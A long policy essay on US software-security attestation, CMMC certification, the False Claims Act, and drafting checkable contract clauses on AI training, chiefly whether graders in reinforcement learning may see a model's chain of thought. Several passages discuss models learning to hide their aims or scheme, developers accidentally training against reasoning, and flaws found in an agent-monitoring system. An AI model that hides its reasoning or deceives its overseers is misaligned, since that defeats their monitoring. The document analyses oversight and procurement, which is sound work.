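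OMB memo M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022), required agencies to obtain a self-attestation from the producer before using software developed or substantially updated after 14 September 2022, the date of the memo. It also covered cloud services, so it would have applied to a developer selling agencies access to a hosted frontier model. Agencies had 270 days to collect attestations for "critical software", such as programs with special system privileges, and a year for all other software.

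NASA notified its suppliers in January 2023, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Update to January 2023 Supplier Documentation Requirements for Software Producers*, but the government did not yet have a common attestation form. On 9 June 2023, two days before the first deadline, *Update to Memorandum M-22-18, Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2023) postponed both deadlines until after OMB had approved the form.

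The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, wrote two drafts of the attestation form and received more than 100 public comments. It released the final version on 11 March 2024, according to its *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts Now Live* (2024). Agencies began requiring the form for critical software in June, with a September deadline for other software, according to JD Supra's *Policy Patches an Update on Software*. The standard contract clause still didn't exist, so agencies were requesting signatures without a uniform rule for doing so.

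### What a vendor signed

The exact wording is in CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024). The signatory attested, "to the best of my knowledge", that the company "presently makes consistent use" of practices in four areas:

- **Development environments.** The company separates and protects the systems on which it builds software, requires more than a password to log in, encrypts credentials and watches for attacks. It also regularly audits which people and components have access.
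- **Source code.** It makes a "good-faith effort" to keep its own code and other companies' components trustworthy.
- **Origins.** It keeps records of where code and components came from, "to the greatest extent feasible".
- **Vulnerabilities.** It checks for security flaws before each release, has a process for fixing them, and lets outsiders report them.

These are conditions on process, so the attestation would be false if a company let its engineers reach the build system with only a password, even if the finished program had no flaws. The form therefore closely resembles a condition on training practices. A company could also sign one attestation for all its products, and Young encouraged agencies to seek attestations that broad.

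The chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company had to sign the attestation form. CISA's second draft had allowed only the chief executive or chief operating officer to sign, according to Federal News Network. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self Attestation Form* lists the change among those that matched industry comments. A signed form covered future versions of the product until the company told agencies that its practices had changed. Wilfully providing false information could be a crime. If an approved outside assessor evaluated the company, nobody there had to sign.

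CISA estimated that the attestation form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete. That is a small burden for a company already following the practices the form covers, but the estimate leaves out the cost of rebuilding a development system to meet them.

A vendor that could not truthfully sign the attestation could still try to keep its customer by naming the practices it did not follow, explaining how it was reducing the resulting risks, and submitting a plan with dates for fixing the problem. Under the 2022 memo, the agency could continue using the software if it found this satisfactory. From 2023, the agency also had to ask OMB for an extension or stop using the software. Losing the customer was a serious penalty on paper, but it would also hurt the agency, so an office that depended on a payroll program had a strong reason to find the vendor's plan satisfactory.

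Only the producer of the finished product had to attest. OMB exempted other companies' components, reasoning that the final producer was best placed to manage their risks. It also exempted free, publicly available products such as web browsers, because users have no chance to negotiate with their producers. The component exemption would leave a large gap for AI. If a small company sold a document-analysis tool that relied on a frontier model, the model would probably count as a component. The company would attest only to how it wrote its own code, and the developer that trained the model would not have to attest at all.

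### Whether companies changed their practices

No public count of the attestations appears to exist. CISA opened a central repository in March 2024, but the federal data catalogue entry, *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts (RSAA)*, lists it as non-public. Vendors could also email the form to individual agencies, and GSA had its own version of the form and its own mailbox (GSA, 2024). OMB planned to collect figures on products that missed the minimum requirements, but does not appear to have published any. Even a complete count would show only how many companies had signed.

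There is little evidence about what companies did differently. DEVOPSdigest's *Assessing the Response (or Lack Thereof) to the Secure Software Attestation Form* reports a survey in which 65% of respondents had never heard of Executive Order 14028 and 84% had not built software bills of materials, which are lists of a program's components, into their development process. The survey is weak evidence because it came from a vendor. The 84% figure is also a poor measure of the form's effect, since Young had let each agency decide whether to require such lists.

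The Biden administration, which had created the attestation policy, made a more telling criticism. In a January 2025 order, President Biden said that some suppliers commit to security practices "yet do not fix well-known exploitable vulnerabilities in their software". He gave no names or numbers, but his administration had little reason to exaggerate the failures of its own policy.

A critic quoted by the security company ReversingLabs predicted that producers would interpret phrases in the form such as "to the greatest extent feasible" in their own favour and use them to resist complaints from agencies. A commentary published by Federal News Network argued that the government should judge the policy by how many solicitations asked for specific data about the origins of code, rather than by how many PDF forms it received. Agencies could demand such evidence, but the decision was mostly left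 to them, so two agencies buying the same product could ask for very different proof.

CISA replied that the form was only a beginning. According to Inside Cybersecurity's *CISA seeks feedback on final common form for secure software self-attestation* (2024), CISA official Shon Lyublanovits acknowledged in May 2024 that the form might not contain everything people wanted and described a "crawl, walk, run" approach. This is a reasonable defence. Before signing, a careful executive will ask whether the company really follows a practice, and the signed statement gives the government something specific to check later, though the approach would work only if the government did check.

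### The plan to add proof

Biden tried to move to that next stage four days before he left office. His Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), called for contract language requiring vendors to send CISA machine-readable attestations, evidence supporting them, and a list of their civilian agency customers. The evidence might include records showing that a security scan had run before each release.

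CISA would check that every form was complete and compare a sample of them with the supporting evidence. If anything was missing or the evidence did not support the attestation, CISA would notify the vendor and the contracting agency and consider the vendor's response. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would publish the results by company and software version. The order encouraged the director to refer failed attestations to the Attorney General.

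This would have given vendors a much better reason to be accurate, because they could no longer have assumed that their forms would go unread, and private customers could have seen the published failures. For AI, an official might similarly compare a developer's promise about blind graders with a sample of its training records.

If every official had met the order's deadlines, the FAR Council would have acted by mid-June 2025. But on 6 June President Trump deleted the whole subsection through Executive Order 14306, published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) criticised "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance checklists ahead of real investment in security. It also argued that departments and agencies were better placed to make technical decisions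 because they could weigh them against their budgets.

Trump kept the instruction for NIST to update its framework, and GovWin IQ's *Trump’s Cybersecurity Order Adjusts Requirements for Software, AI and Other Technologies* notes that the self-attestation requirement also remained. For the next seven months, vendors still had to sign attestations, but the government no longer planned to check a sample of them.

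### How the duty ended

On 23 January 2026, OMB ended the government-wide attestation requirement with memo M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought 2026), which rescinded both of Young's memos. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and develop policies suited to their own risks. They may continue to use the attestation form and may require vendors to provide a list of components on request.

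A vendor may therefore have to sign the form for one agency but not for another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes this as a move away from a standardised approach. Vought argued that no single method suits every agency, that Young's policy had diverted agencies from tailoring their requirements, and that it had neglected insecure hardware. He has a point about tailoring, since a flaw in a system that pays benefits is more dangerous than one in a room-booking tool. But a vendor facing many different requests has less reason to rebuild its development process around any of them.

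Vought also called the old process "unproven". This was fair, because there was little evidence that it had improved software. But the administration had itself cancelled the plan that might have produced such evidence.

The timing would worry anyone planning a similar condition on training. The government took just over three years to get from Biden's Executive Order 14028 to the first required forms. The duty then applied to all covered software for about sixteen months. Vought ended it in a memo of less than two pages, without a vote in Congress and without Trump having to revoke the order. A clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation would have been harder to remove, although agencies can sometimes weaken such clauses with class deviations.

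A company that rebuilt its development system in 2023 to prepare for the form spent money on a requirement that soon became optional. A competitor that delayed may have avoided much of that cost. Frontier developers could likewise decide to wait before meeting an expensive training condition, especially if it might be dropped before they finish training their next model. The investment would be safer if the practice also benefited the developer. A more secure build system remains useful after the government stops asking about it, but a developer may see little reason to keep a training practice that only makes a model slower.

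### The framework's extension to AI models

In July 2024, NIST extended the framework to AI in Special Publication 800-218A, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*. A foundation model is a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and "dual-use" refers to its potential for serious misuse. The publication is guidance for developers and for organisations that buy or build on their models. It came out four months after the common attestation form, which had no items specific to AI training.

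These are its main recommendations on training data, weights and training environments:

| Subject | What the developer should do | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and origin of training data | Check the data for poisoning, bias and tampering, and track where it came from | Corrupt or unsuitable data |
| Access to training data | Prevent unauthorised access and changes | Theft and tampering |
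| Adversarial examples | Include examples of attacks in training and testing data | Hostile inputs |
| Model weights | Prevent unauthorised access and changes | Theft and tampering |
| Training environment | Separate and protect the systems, and monitor them for suspicious activity | Intruders and misuse |

Some of these steps affect a model's behaviour. Training on examples of attacks, for instance, can make a model harder to manipulate. But the recommendations are mainly about keeping other people from stealing or corrupting the model. Scheming can arise without an intruder, because a developer could protect its data and weights perfectly, run exactly the training it intended, and still reward a model for hiding its aims.

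Blind grading shows that a security rule can come close to being a rule about a model's dispositions without becoming one. It is an access restriction, because it prevents the grader from reading the model's chain of thought. The common form already required companies to audit access among components of their development systems, and similar records for a training system could show whether graders had received the chain of thought. However, NIST is concerned with *unauthorised* access, so a developer that deliberately gives its graders the chain of thought has no security breach to report.

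A buyer could close that gap by asking NIST to add a task on what graders may read. This would be harder than writing most of the original framework, because AI researchers still disagree about whether graders should ever see a model's reasoning, whereas few security experts in 2021 would have argued that a password alone was enough to protect a build system. NIST might therefore only describe the options, and a vendor could then sign the form whichever option it had chosen.

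## Cybersecurity certification and penalties for false promises

The Pentagon faced the problem of unchecked promises before the civilian agencies did, and went further in trying to solve it. Its suppliers hold much sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings of missile parts. Since the end of 2017, contractors with such information have had to meet 110 security requirements in NIST's Special Publication 800-171, including rules on who can log in, how the company monitors its systems and what it does after an attack.

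For several years the department mostly took contractors at their word. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample of them and found that they did not consistently take required steps, such as asking for more than a password at login. In late 2020 the department began requiring contractors to calculate their own scores, which could range from −203 to a perfect 110, and enter them in a government database. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, reported a score of 104, but an outside consultant later put the correct figure at −142.

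### Levels, assessors and a long wait

The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which someone other than the contractor would check the most important promises. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) traces the programme to a provision in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020. The first version had five levels, which the department cut to three in 2021.

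| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Planned check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary non-public contract information | 15 | The company assesses itself every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | The company or, in most cases, an outside assessor checks every three years |
| 3 | Sensitive information that foreign states are most likely to target | 110, plus 24 stricter ones | Government assessors check every three years |

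A company official must also affirm compliance every year, so each company regularly makes a new signed statement to the government.

The department published the programme's rules in October 2024. The rule that put CMMC into contracts followed on 10 September 2025 and took effect that November, almost six years after the 2020 act. It requires subcontractors to submit their own affirmations and self-assessments (Federal Register, 2025), but exempts purchases solely of commercial off-the-shelf items. This exemption would matter for AI because a frontier model sold unchanged to everyone looks a lot like an off-the-shelf item.

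The department planned four phases, a year apart. The first relied on self-assessment, and the second would have brought outside assessors into contracts from 10 November 2026. Capacity was a concern because the department expected about 77,000 organisations to need an outside Level 2 assessment eventually, but fewer than 100 firms were authorised to do them when the first phase began. Each firm would have had to complete more than 750 assessments every three years.

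### The pause

On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended the second phase of its cybersecurity certification program before it began and ordered a review, leaving the self-assessments in place. Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* reports that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and bureaucracy that drove small businesses away.

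In the 2024 rule, the department estimated that an outside Level 2 assessment and the yearly affirmations would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years. It left out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, reasoning that contractors already had to meet them. The head of a five-person company told a House subcommittee in November 2026 that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. He wanted the department to mark sensitive information more carefully so that fewer companies would need certification, not to lower its standards.

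The department received more than 1,100 responses to its review, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many respondents would have paid for the assessments, so their support is unsurprising. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, defended the programme as an industry-led alternative to bureaucracy, but it also had a clear interest in the programme's survival. The task force has since outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the pause was still in force in mid-November.

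During the pause, officials may ask only for self-assessments in new contracts and must remove requirements for outside assessments from existing ones, according to the National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*. The department can still send its own assessors to selected companies. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by Redspin, a company that sells CMMC assessments, were continuing toward certification or already had it. Redspin has an interest in that answer, although a company that has already paid for most of the preparation has good reason to finish.

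Cost would be a weaker reason to drop outside checks on frontier developers, since $200,000 is trivial to them. Finding assessors would be harder, because few people outside the developers understand large reinforcement learning runs, while thousands know how to check a login system.

Without outside assessors, the programme depends on companies telling the truth. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* points out that a signed affirmation is a representation to the government, so enforcement now depends more on the accuracy of self-assessments. The main penalty for an inaccurate self-assessment comes from a much older law.

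### The False Claims Act

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, after suppliers had cheated the Union army during the Civil War. It makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for government money, or knowingly makes a false statement that is material to such a claim. To win, the government has to establish several things:

- The company asked for payment, or caused someone else to ask.
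- The claim was false, or relied on a false statement.
- The company knew this. The Act counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge, but not an honest mistake.
- The falsehood was material, meaning that it could naturally influence the decision to pay.

A company found liable under the False Claims Act owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim, which ranged from $14,308 to $28,619 in 2025. A company that reports its own violation within 30 days and cooperates may owe only double the loss.

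Materiality is often the hardest part to prove. The leading case, *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), began with the death of a teenager treated at a Massachusetts mental health clinic. Several staff lacked the qualifications that state rules required, but the clinic billed Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, as though they were qualified. The Supreme Court held that a bill can be false if an omission makes its description of the service misleading.

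The Court also called the materiality test "demanding". Labeling a term material in the contract isn't enough to make it so, and a minor breach isn't material. If the government pays in full while actually knowing about a breach, that is very strong evidence that the term wasn't material. M-26-04's instruction to label the unbiased AI terms as material therefore helps the government but doesn't settle whether they are.

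### What companies have paid

In 2021 the Justice Department began using the Act systematically against contractors that broke cybersecurity promises. These are some of the main settlements:

| Company | Year | Sum | Promise allegedly broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million | It met the cybersecurity terms of its defense and NASA contracts |
| Verizon Business | 2023 | $4.1 million | Its internet service for agencies had the required security controls |
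| Penn State University | 2024 | $1.25 million | It would meet SP 800-171 and close known gaps by stated dates |
| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million | It met SP 800-171 and reported an accurate score |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million | A system used for defense work had the required protections |
| Illumina | 2025 | $9.8 million | Its gene-sequencing software met cybersecurity standards |
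| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | 2025 | $875,000 | A laboratory had basic protections and an accurate score |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | 2026 | $13 million | They had security plans, required controls and suitable cloud storage |

These settlements show what the government is willing to pursue, although they are not findings of liability and companies sometimes settle to avoid the cost of a trial. The allegations against ILC covered almost seven years and did not identify any cyberattack or data breach, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The government objected to missing security controls, unsuitable cloud storage, missing plans and inaccurate assessments.

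The Illumina settlement comes closest to a case about training. It concerned alleged false statements about how Illumina designed and developed a commercial product, whereas most of the other companies had promised to protect the government's information on their own networks. The Justice Department maintained that Illumina's statements were false whether or not anyone had exploited the product's flaws. A false promise about graders could lead to a similar claim even if the model had never deceived anyone.

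### A false promise about graders

Suppose an agency buys a year's access to a frontier model for $2 million, paid in twelve monthly installments. In January a vice-president of the developer certifies that "no automated grader used in reinforcement learning of the delivered model received its chain of thought". In April an engineer finds that a configuration error in one training run had sent the model's full reasoning to a grader. She tells her manager and shows him the logs. Nobody tells the agency, and the company sends eight more invoices between May and December.

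Each invoice is a claim under the Act. If the developer had sold the model through a reseller, the reseller would have sent the invoices, but the Act also covers a company that causes someone else to make a false claim. A developer that gave its reseller a false certificate could therefore be liable even without a federal contract of its own. This would partly make up for weak flow-down clauses, as long as the developer had signed something.

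The government would have little trouble proving the certificate false, since it covers every grader and one bad run makes it untrue. The same logs would be much weaker evidence under GSA's current clause, because a developer can make "reasonable efforts" and still have an accident.

Whether the company knew its statement was false depends on the date. Until April it may simply have been mistaken, as OpenAI was about its own graders. The government could still argue that signing such an absolute statement without checking was reckless, particularly after two leading developers had announced accidents of this kind. From May the company can't claim it was mistaken, because a manager knew about the error and the company kept sending invoices.

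Whether the promise was material depends on how the agency behaved. If the agency gave bidders extra points for blind graders and runs a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, the promise clearly affected what it was willing to buy. If it copied the promise from a template and never mentioned it again, the developer can argue that the promise didn't matter to the agency. The government could therefore win a case involving one agency and lose a case involving another, even though the developer told both the same lie.

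The developer's lawyers would probably begin with the certificate's wording. Developers sometimes penalise long reasoning during training, and a program that does so has to measure the reasoning. It is debatable whether such a program "received" the chain of thought. If the engineer had found only a program of this kind, the certificate might be true. But in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023) the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendant actually believed. An internal email calling the exposure "a breach of our federal certificate" would greatly weaken a defence based on an innocent reading that the lawyers thought of later.

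The developer could also argue that the government knew and paid anyway. This defence would fail here because nobody told the agency. It would be strong if the developer had reported the exposure in April and the agency had kept paying. An agency whose staff depend on the model might well keep paying, which would weaken any later case. But the rule gives the developer a good reason to disclose problems early.

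Finally, the developer could argue that the breach didn't affect the model's value, because the agency got an assistant that wrote its letters and summarised its files, and nobody can show that the exposed run made it less honest. The D.C. Circuit considered a comparable argument in 2010. Science Applications International Corporation had assured the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it had no conflicts of interest while advising on the recycling of slightly radioactive material. A jury set damages at the full amount the government had paid, before the award was tripled. The appeals court ordered a new decision on damages because the trial judge had told jurors to ignore the value of the advice.

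For the eight invoices, worth about $1.33 million, the result would vary enormously with the court's view of that question:

| View of the breach | Loss before tripling | Total with penalties, at 2025 rates |
|---|---|---|
| The agency got nothing it would have paid for | $1.33 million | $4.1 million to $4.2 million |
| The model was worth 5% less | $67,000 | $314,000 to $429,000 |
| The model was worth the same | None | $114,000 to $229,000 |

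Even the highest figure, $4 million, is little more than half an hour of revenue at Anthropic's current run rate. Under a OneGov deal at $1 per agency, tripling the whole price would give $3. The threat becomes serious when the developer makes the same promise in many contracts or in one very large one, because the loss grows with sales. A fraud case can also lead agencies to suspend or bar the company from further federal work, and it lets government lawyers demand internal training records. A developer might fear that demand more than the $4 million.

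The Act also has a basic limit as a safety tool, because it punishes lying rather than bad training. A developer that refuses to certify anything about its graders, or truthfully reports that they saw everything, has made no false claim.

### Why it may take an insider

The government would probably never have discovered the error in this example on its own. An auditor can inspect a contractor's login system while it is in use, but the training run ended months before the agency bought the model. The evidence is in logs and configuration files that only the developer's staff can open.

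The False Claims Act deals with this by letting private individuals sue on the government's behalf. A whistleblower files a complaint in secret, and the Justice Department decides whether to take over the case. The whistleblower normally receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the department takes over and 25% to 30% if it doesn't. The Act also protects employees from retaliation. Whistleblowers started six of the seven pre-2026 cases in the table, and Verizon reported itself in the other.

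If the contract is small, the reward may not be enough to tempt an AI engineer to report a false promise. A quarter of $4.1 million is about $1 million, roughly what an experienced engineer might cost a frontier developer for a year, and she would risk her career and possibly her shares. At 15% of $314,000, she would receive $47,000. People also report wrongdoing out of conscience, and engineers who work on AI safety may care more than most about a false statement about it. But the financial incentive would be much stronger for a promise attached to a $200 million agreement.

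A constitutional challenge threatens this arrangement. In September 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, of the federal district court in Tampa, dismissed a health care case, *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*, because a private person had brought it. She reasoned that someone who sues on behalf of the United States exercises executive power, which the Constitution reserves for properly appointed officers. Other courts had rejected this argument for decades, and defenders of such private suits note that the first Congress passed similar laws. The case went to the Eleventh Circuit on appeal.

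If higher courts adopted Mizelle's view, the Justice Department could still sue, and an engineer could still give it the logs. But she could no longer bring the case herself when officials were too busy or unwilling to act. This would matter a lot for AI, because an administration might not want to sue a developer whose models its own military was using.

### Whether Congress has extended this to AI developers

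Section 1513 of the U.S. National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for FY2026, enacted in December 2025, directs the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI that the department acquires. The secretary must build it on existing programmes such as CMMC as far as possible, then put its requirements into contracts with companies that develop or host the AI. Section 1512 calls for a policy on AI used within the department, covering risks such as poisoned data and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* summarises both sections.

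Section 1513 covers model weights, training data and "details of any methods and algorithms used to develop such system". It treats those details mainly as things to protect from theft and tampering, rather than as methods to regulate. Its mention of "training" refers to courses for the department's workforce. Like NIST's guidance for AI developers, the section doesn't restrict what a grader may read.

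The secretary must also weigh the benefits of each security requirement against how much it would slow AI development, and a developer could use this to argue against any practice that delayed its models. The requirements apply to companies that have an agreement with the department, so a developer that sells only through a cloud company may fall outside them. The act sets no deadline for the framework and required only a progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026. A month later, the department suspended outside assessments under the programme that the framework is supposed to build on.

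In *AI Supply Chain and Security*, Freshfields expects AI suppliers to have the same experience as defense contractors. It expects those that sign without understanding the requirements to end up paying settlements, and those that prepare early to gain a competitive edge. This seems plausible for security promises, but it would apply to a training practice only if the framework or a contract named that practice.

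The defense act for 2027 is not finished. The House has passed its version, but a Senate vote to open debate failed 50 to 46 in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The act was still open at the start of December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a push to add chip export limits to it.

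A separate Senate bill, S. 5601, targets frontier developers more directly. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, it would cover companies with at least $100 million in defense AI contracts that have spent $1 billion on AI research over three years, or that use a model from a company that has. They would have to report how they vet staff, control access and prevent theft or tampering, and warn the department within 72 hours of an acute national security risk. Like section 1513, the bill does not regulate training practices, but it would make contractors recertify their reports at least every 90 days. If Congress added a question about graders, a developer that discovered an exposure in April would have to correct its answer by July or sign a statement it knew to be false.

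## Writing a clause about training that can be checked

A false promise about training costs a developer something only if the promise is precise enough to be false and someone can find out that it is. A clause that meets both conditions has to settle seven things:

- the act it requires or forbids;
- the models and training runs it covers;
- the evidence the developer must keep;
- who may inspect that evidence;
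- when the developer must report a change or a breach;
- how the developer can put a breach right, which lawyers call the cure;
- what the agency may do in the meantime, or if the cure fails.

### A weak draft and a strong one

A clause on blind graders can mention most of these and settle none of them:

> The contractor shall use reasonable efforts to avoid training the model against its chain of thought. It shall keep appropriate records, provide relevant information on request, and notify the agency of any change that materially weakens the model's safety. The parties shall resolve any breach in good faith.

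A stronger draft is longer. Its numbers are only illustrations.

> 1. No grader, human or program, that influenced the delivered model's reinforcement learning received any part or summary of a chain of thought. A program that only measures the length of the text is not a grader.
> 2. This covers every reinforcement learning run between the end of pre-training and the delivered weights, and every later version supplied under the contract.
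> 3. The developer shall keep the reward code, its settings and the exact text sent to graders in storage that nobody can alter, until three years after the contract ends. For large runs it may keep a random sample of 100,000 grader inputs, with at least 1,000 from each set of tasks and each week of training.
> 4. An independent assessor chosen by the agency may examine this material on the developer's premises, run tests on it and interview any employee in private. The agency shall receive the full findings.
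> 5. The developer shall report any exposure within seven days of discovering it, whatever its apparent effect, and give 60 days' notice before changing the practice.
> 6. Within 60 days of reporting an exposure, the developer shall measure its effect and put safeguards in place. The next major version shall be free of the fault.
> 7. Until then the agency may withhold 5 percent of its fees, or 25 percent if someone other than the developer discovered the exposure. It may also end the order without charge.
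> 8. A contractor that did not train the model shall obtain the developer's signature on these terms.

Under the weak draft, the two sides could argue for months about whether an exposure counted as training "against" the reasoning. The strong draft depends only on what text reached a grader, because the effect of that text is much harder to establish. Redwood Research points out that two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree in 3% of cases just because their instructions differ slightly. A comparison of scores could therefore miss an effect in 1% of cases, which in a very large training run might still be enough to teach a model to hide something.

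The strong draft uses the past tense because training is usually over by the time an agency buys the model. It includes human raters because a low score for an ugly plan has the same effect on the model whether a person or a program gives it. It also covers every run since pre-training, so that a developer can't certify only the last and cleanest stage.

Even so, it misses faults inherited from older models. Developers sometimes train a new model on text written by an older one, and the new model can pick up faults in the older one's reasoning. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading. An agency could ask for a list of those uses.

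The storage rule resembles another of OpenAI's recommendations, reported by The Indian Express, to keep agent transcripts in write-once storage so that nobody can edit them before an investigation. Under the weak draft, the "appropriate records" might not exist by the time anyone asked for them, and the developer would decide which information was "relevant".

An exposure is difficult to cure because a developer can't remove the effects of one affected week of reinforcement learning from finished weights. It would have to return to an earlier copy of the model and repeat all the training that followed. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI reran the training of one affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, to measure the effect of the exposure, but did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Under the strong draft, a measurement and extra safeguards are therefore enough for the current model,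 and a clean process is required only for the next one.

Withholding fees at two rates gives the developer a reason to look for its own mistakes. OpenAI found its exposures because it looked for them, and its lawyers might have advised against the search if the penalty had been heavy and fixed.

### Signatures, documents and logs

An attestation is the cheapest check. It shows that a named person was willing to sign, and it can support a later fraud case. It is evidence of what happened in a training run only if the signatory investigated before signing.

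Model documentation is better, because outsiders can compare the details in a system card with other evidence. But a developer can document only what it knows. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two technical errors that exposed reasoning during the training of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed the smaller one, which affected less than 0.01% of samples, in the model's system card. The larger one, which caused the 8% exposure in three of Anthropic's models, had gone unnoticed for a long time, and Anthropic left it out of the card, apparently in good faith.

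An assessor who can open the logs and the reward code doesn't depend on what the developer has noticed. Redwood Research suggests two procedures:

- Take a random sample of the exact inputs to the reward function and read them. If they contain the model's reasoning, the grader had access to it.
- Take some completed attempts, change only the reasoning in each, and run the grader again. If the score changes by more than its normal random variation, the grader was using the reasoning.

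Reading the grader's inputs is the better test of the strong draft, because a grader may receive the reasoning but usually ignore it, and altering the reasoning would then often leave the grade unchanged. Altering the reasoning is easier to automate, though, and can catch a leak through a path nobody thought to read.

The rarer the fault, the more inputs the assessor has to read. If a share *p* of the inputs contain reasoning, a random sample of *n* inputs misses all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A sample of 100 has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing a fault that affects 8% of inputs, but a 99% chance of missing one that affects 0.01%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, the assessor needs (1 − *p*)^*n* to be 0.05 or less. For small values of *p*, that means reading about 3/*p* inputs, or 30,000 when *p* is 0.01%.

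By the same calculation, a clean sample of 100,000 makes an overall exposure rate above 0.003% unlikely. The strong draft also spreads the sample over tasks and weeks because Anthropic's smaller error was concentrated near the end of training, where Redwood Research thinks some stages may be especially influential. If software searches every stored input, people need to read only enough of them to check the software.

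This work needn't take long. Researchers at Redwood guess that one person could have found the 8% fault in a few hours, and that a couple of weeks would have produced a process for catching such faults before training. They call their account of events inside Anthropic wild speculation, but the estimate is plausible, since the task is mostly reading text files. Reading the logs won't reveal a run that the developer left out of them.

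Interviews can help with that, because an engineer may mention a discarded run or a team that builds its own graders instead of using the company's standard code. Interviews also reveal what people were trying to do. Redwood attributes an earlier exposure, in Claude Opus 4, to unclear priorities about whether Anthropic wanted to avoid training on the reasoning at all. The logs would have recorded the exposure but not that confusion. Interviews only work if the assessor chooses whom to speak with and no manager is in the room.

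### Evaluators inside the companies

A resident (or embedded) evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months and can follow up on things that no clause covers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first resident evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that critics see a conflict of interest, because Anthropic will pay Faculty directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In October Anthropic gave employee-level access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants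 independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". That seems right for a full audit, but six people could easily settle one question about graders.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The one with Apollo Research is the most relevant to a purchasing clause. Six of Apollo's people will spend four months testing four claims, including "Training did not incentivize subversion", and will have access to relevant training data and records of interventions in training. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of its models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

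The terms leave OpenAI with considerable control. It chooses which employees Apollo can interview and can withhold information to protect intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal, which is a useful protection. METR said in October that outside experts should ideally have access comparable to an employee's when examining training code.

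thezvi objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For a buyer this is the most important gap, since a clause on training turns a practice into a commitment and the agency needs to know whether the developer kept it.

In an earlier pilot, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at OpenAI in July and August 2026, and their deep access helped them find several new weaknesses in its system for monitoring agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive details, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. An agency that relies on a resident evaluator may likewise learn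 little of what the evaluator finds, so it needs its own right to the full report and to a later report on the repairs.

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

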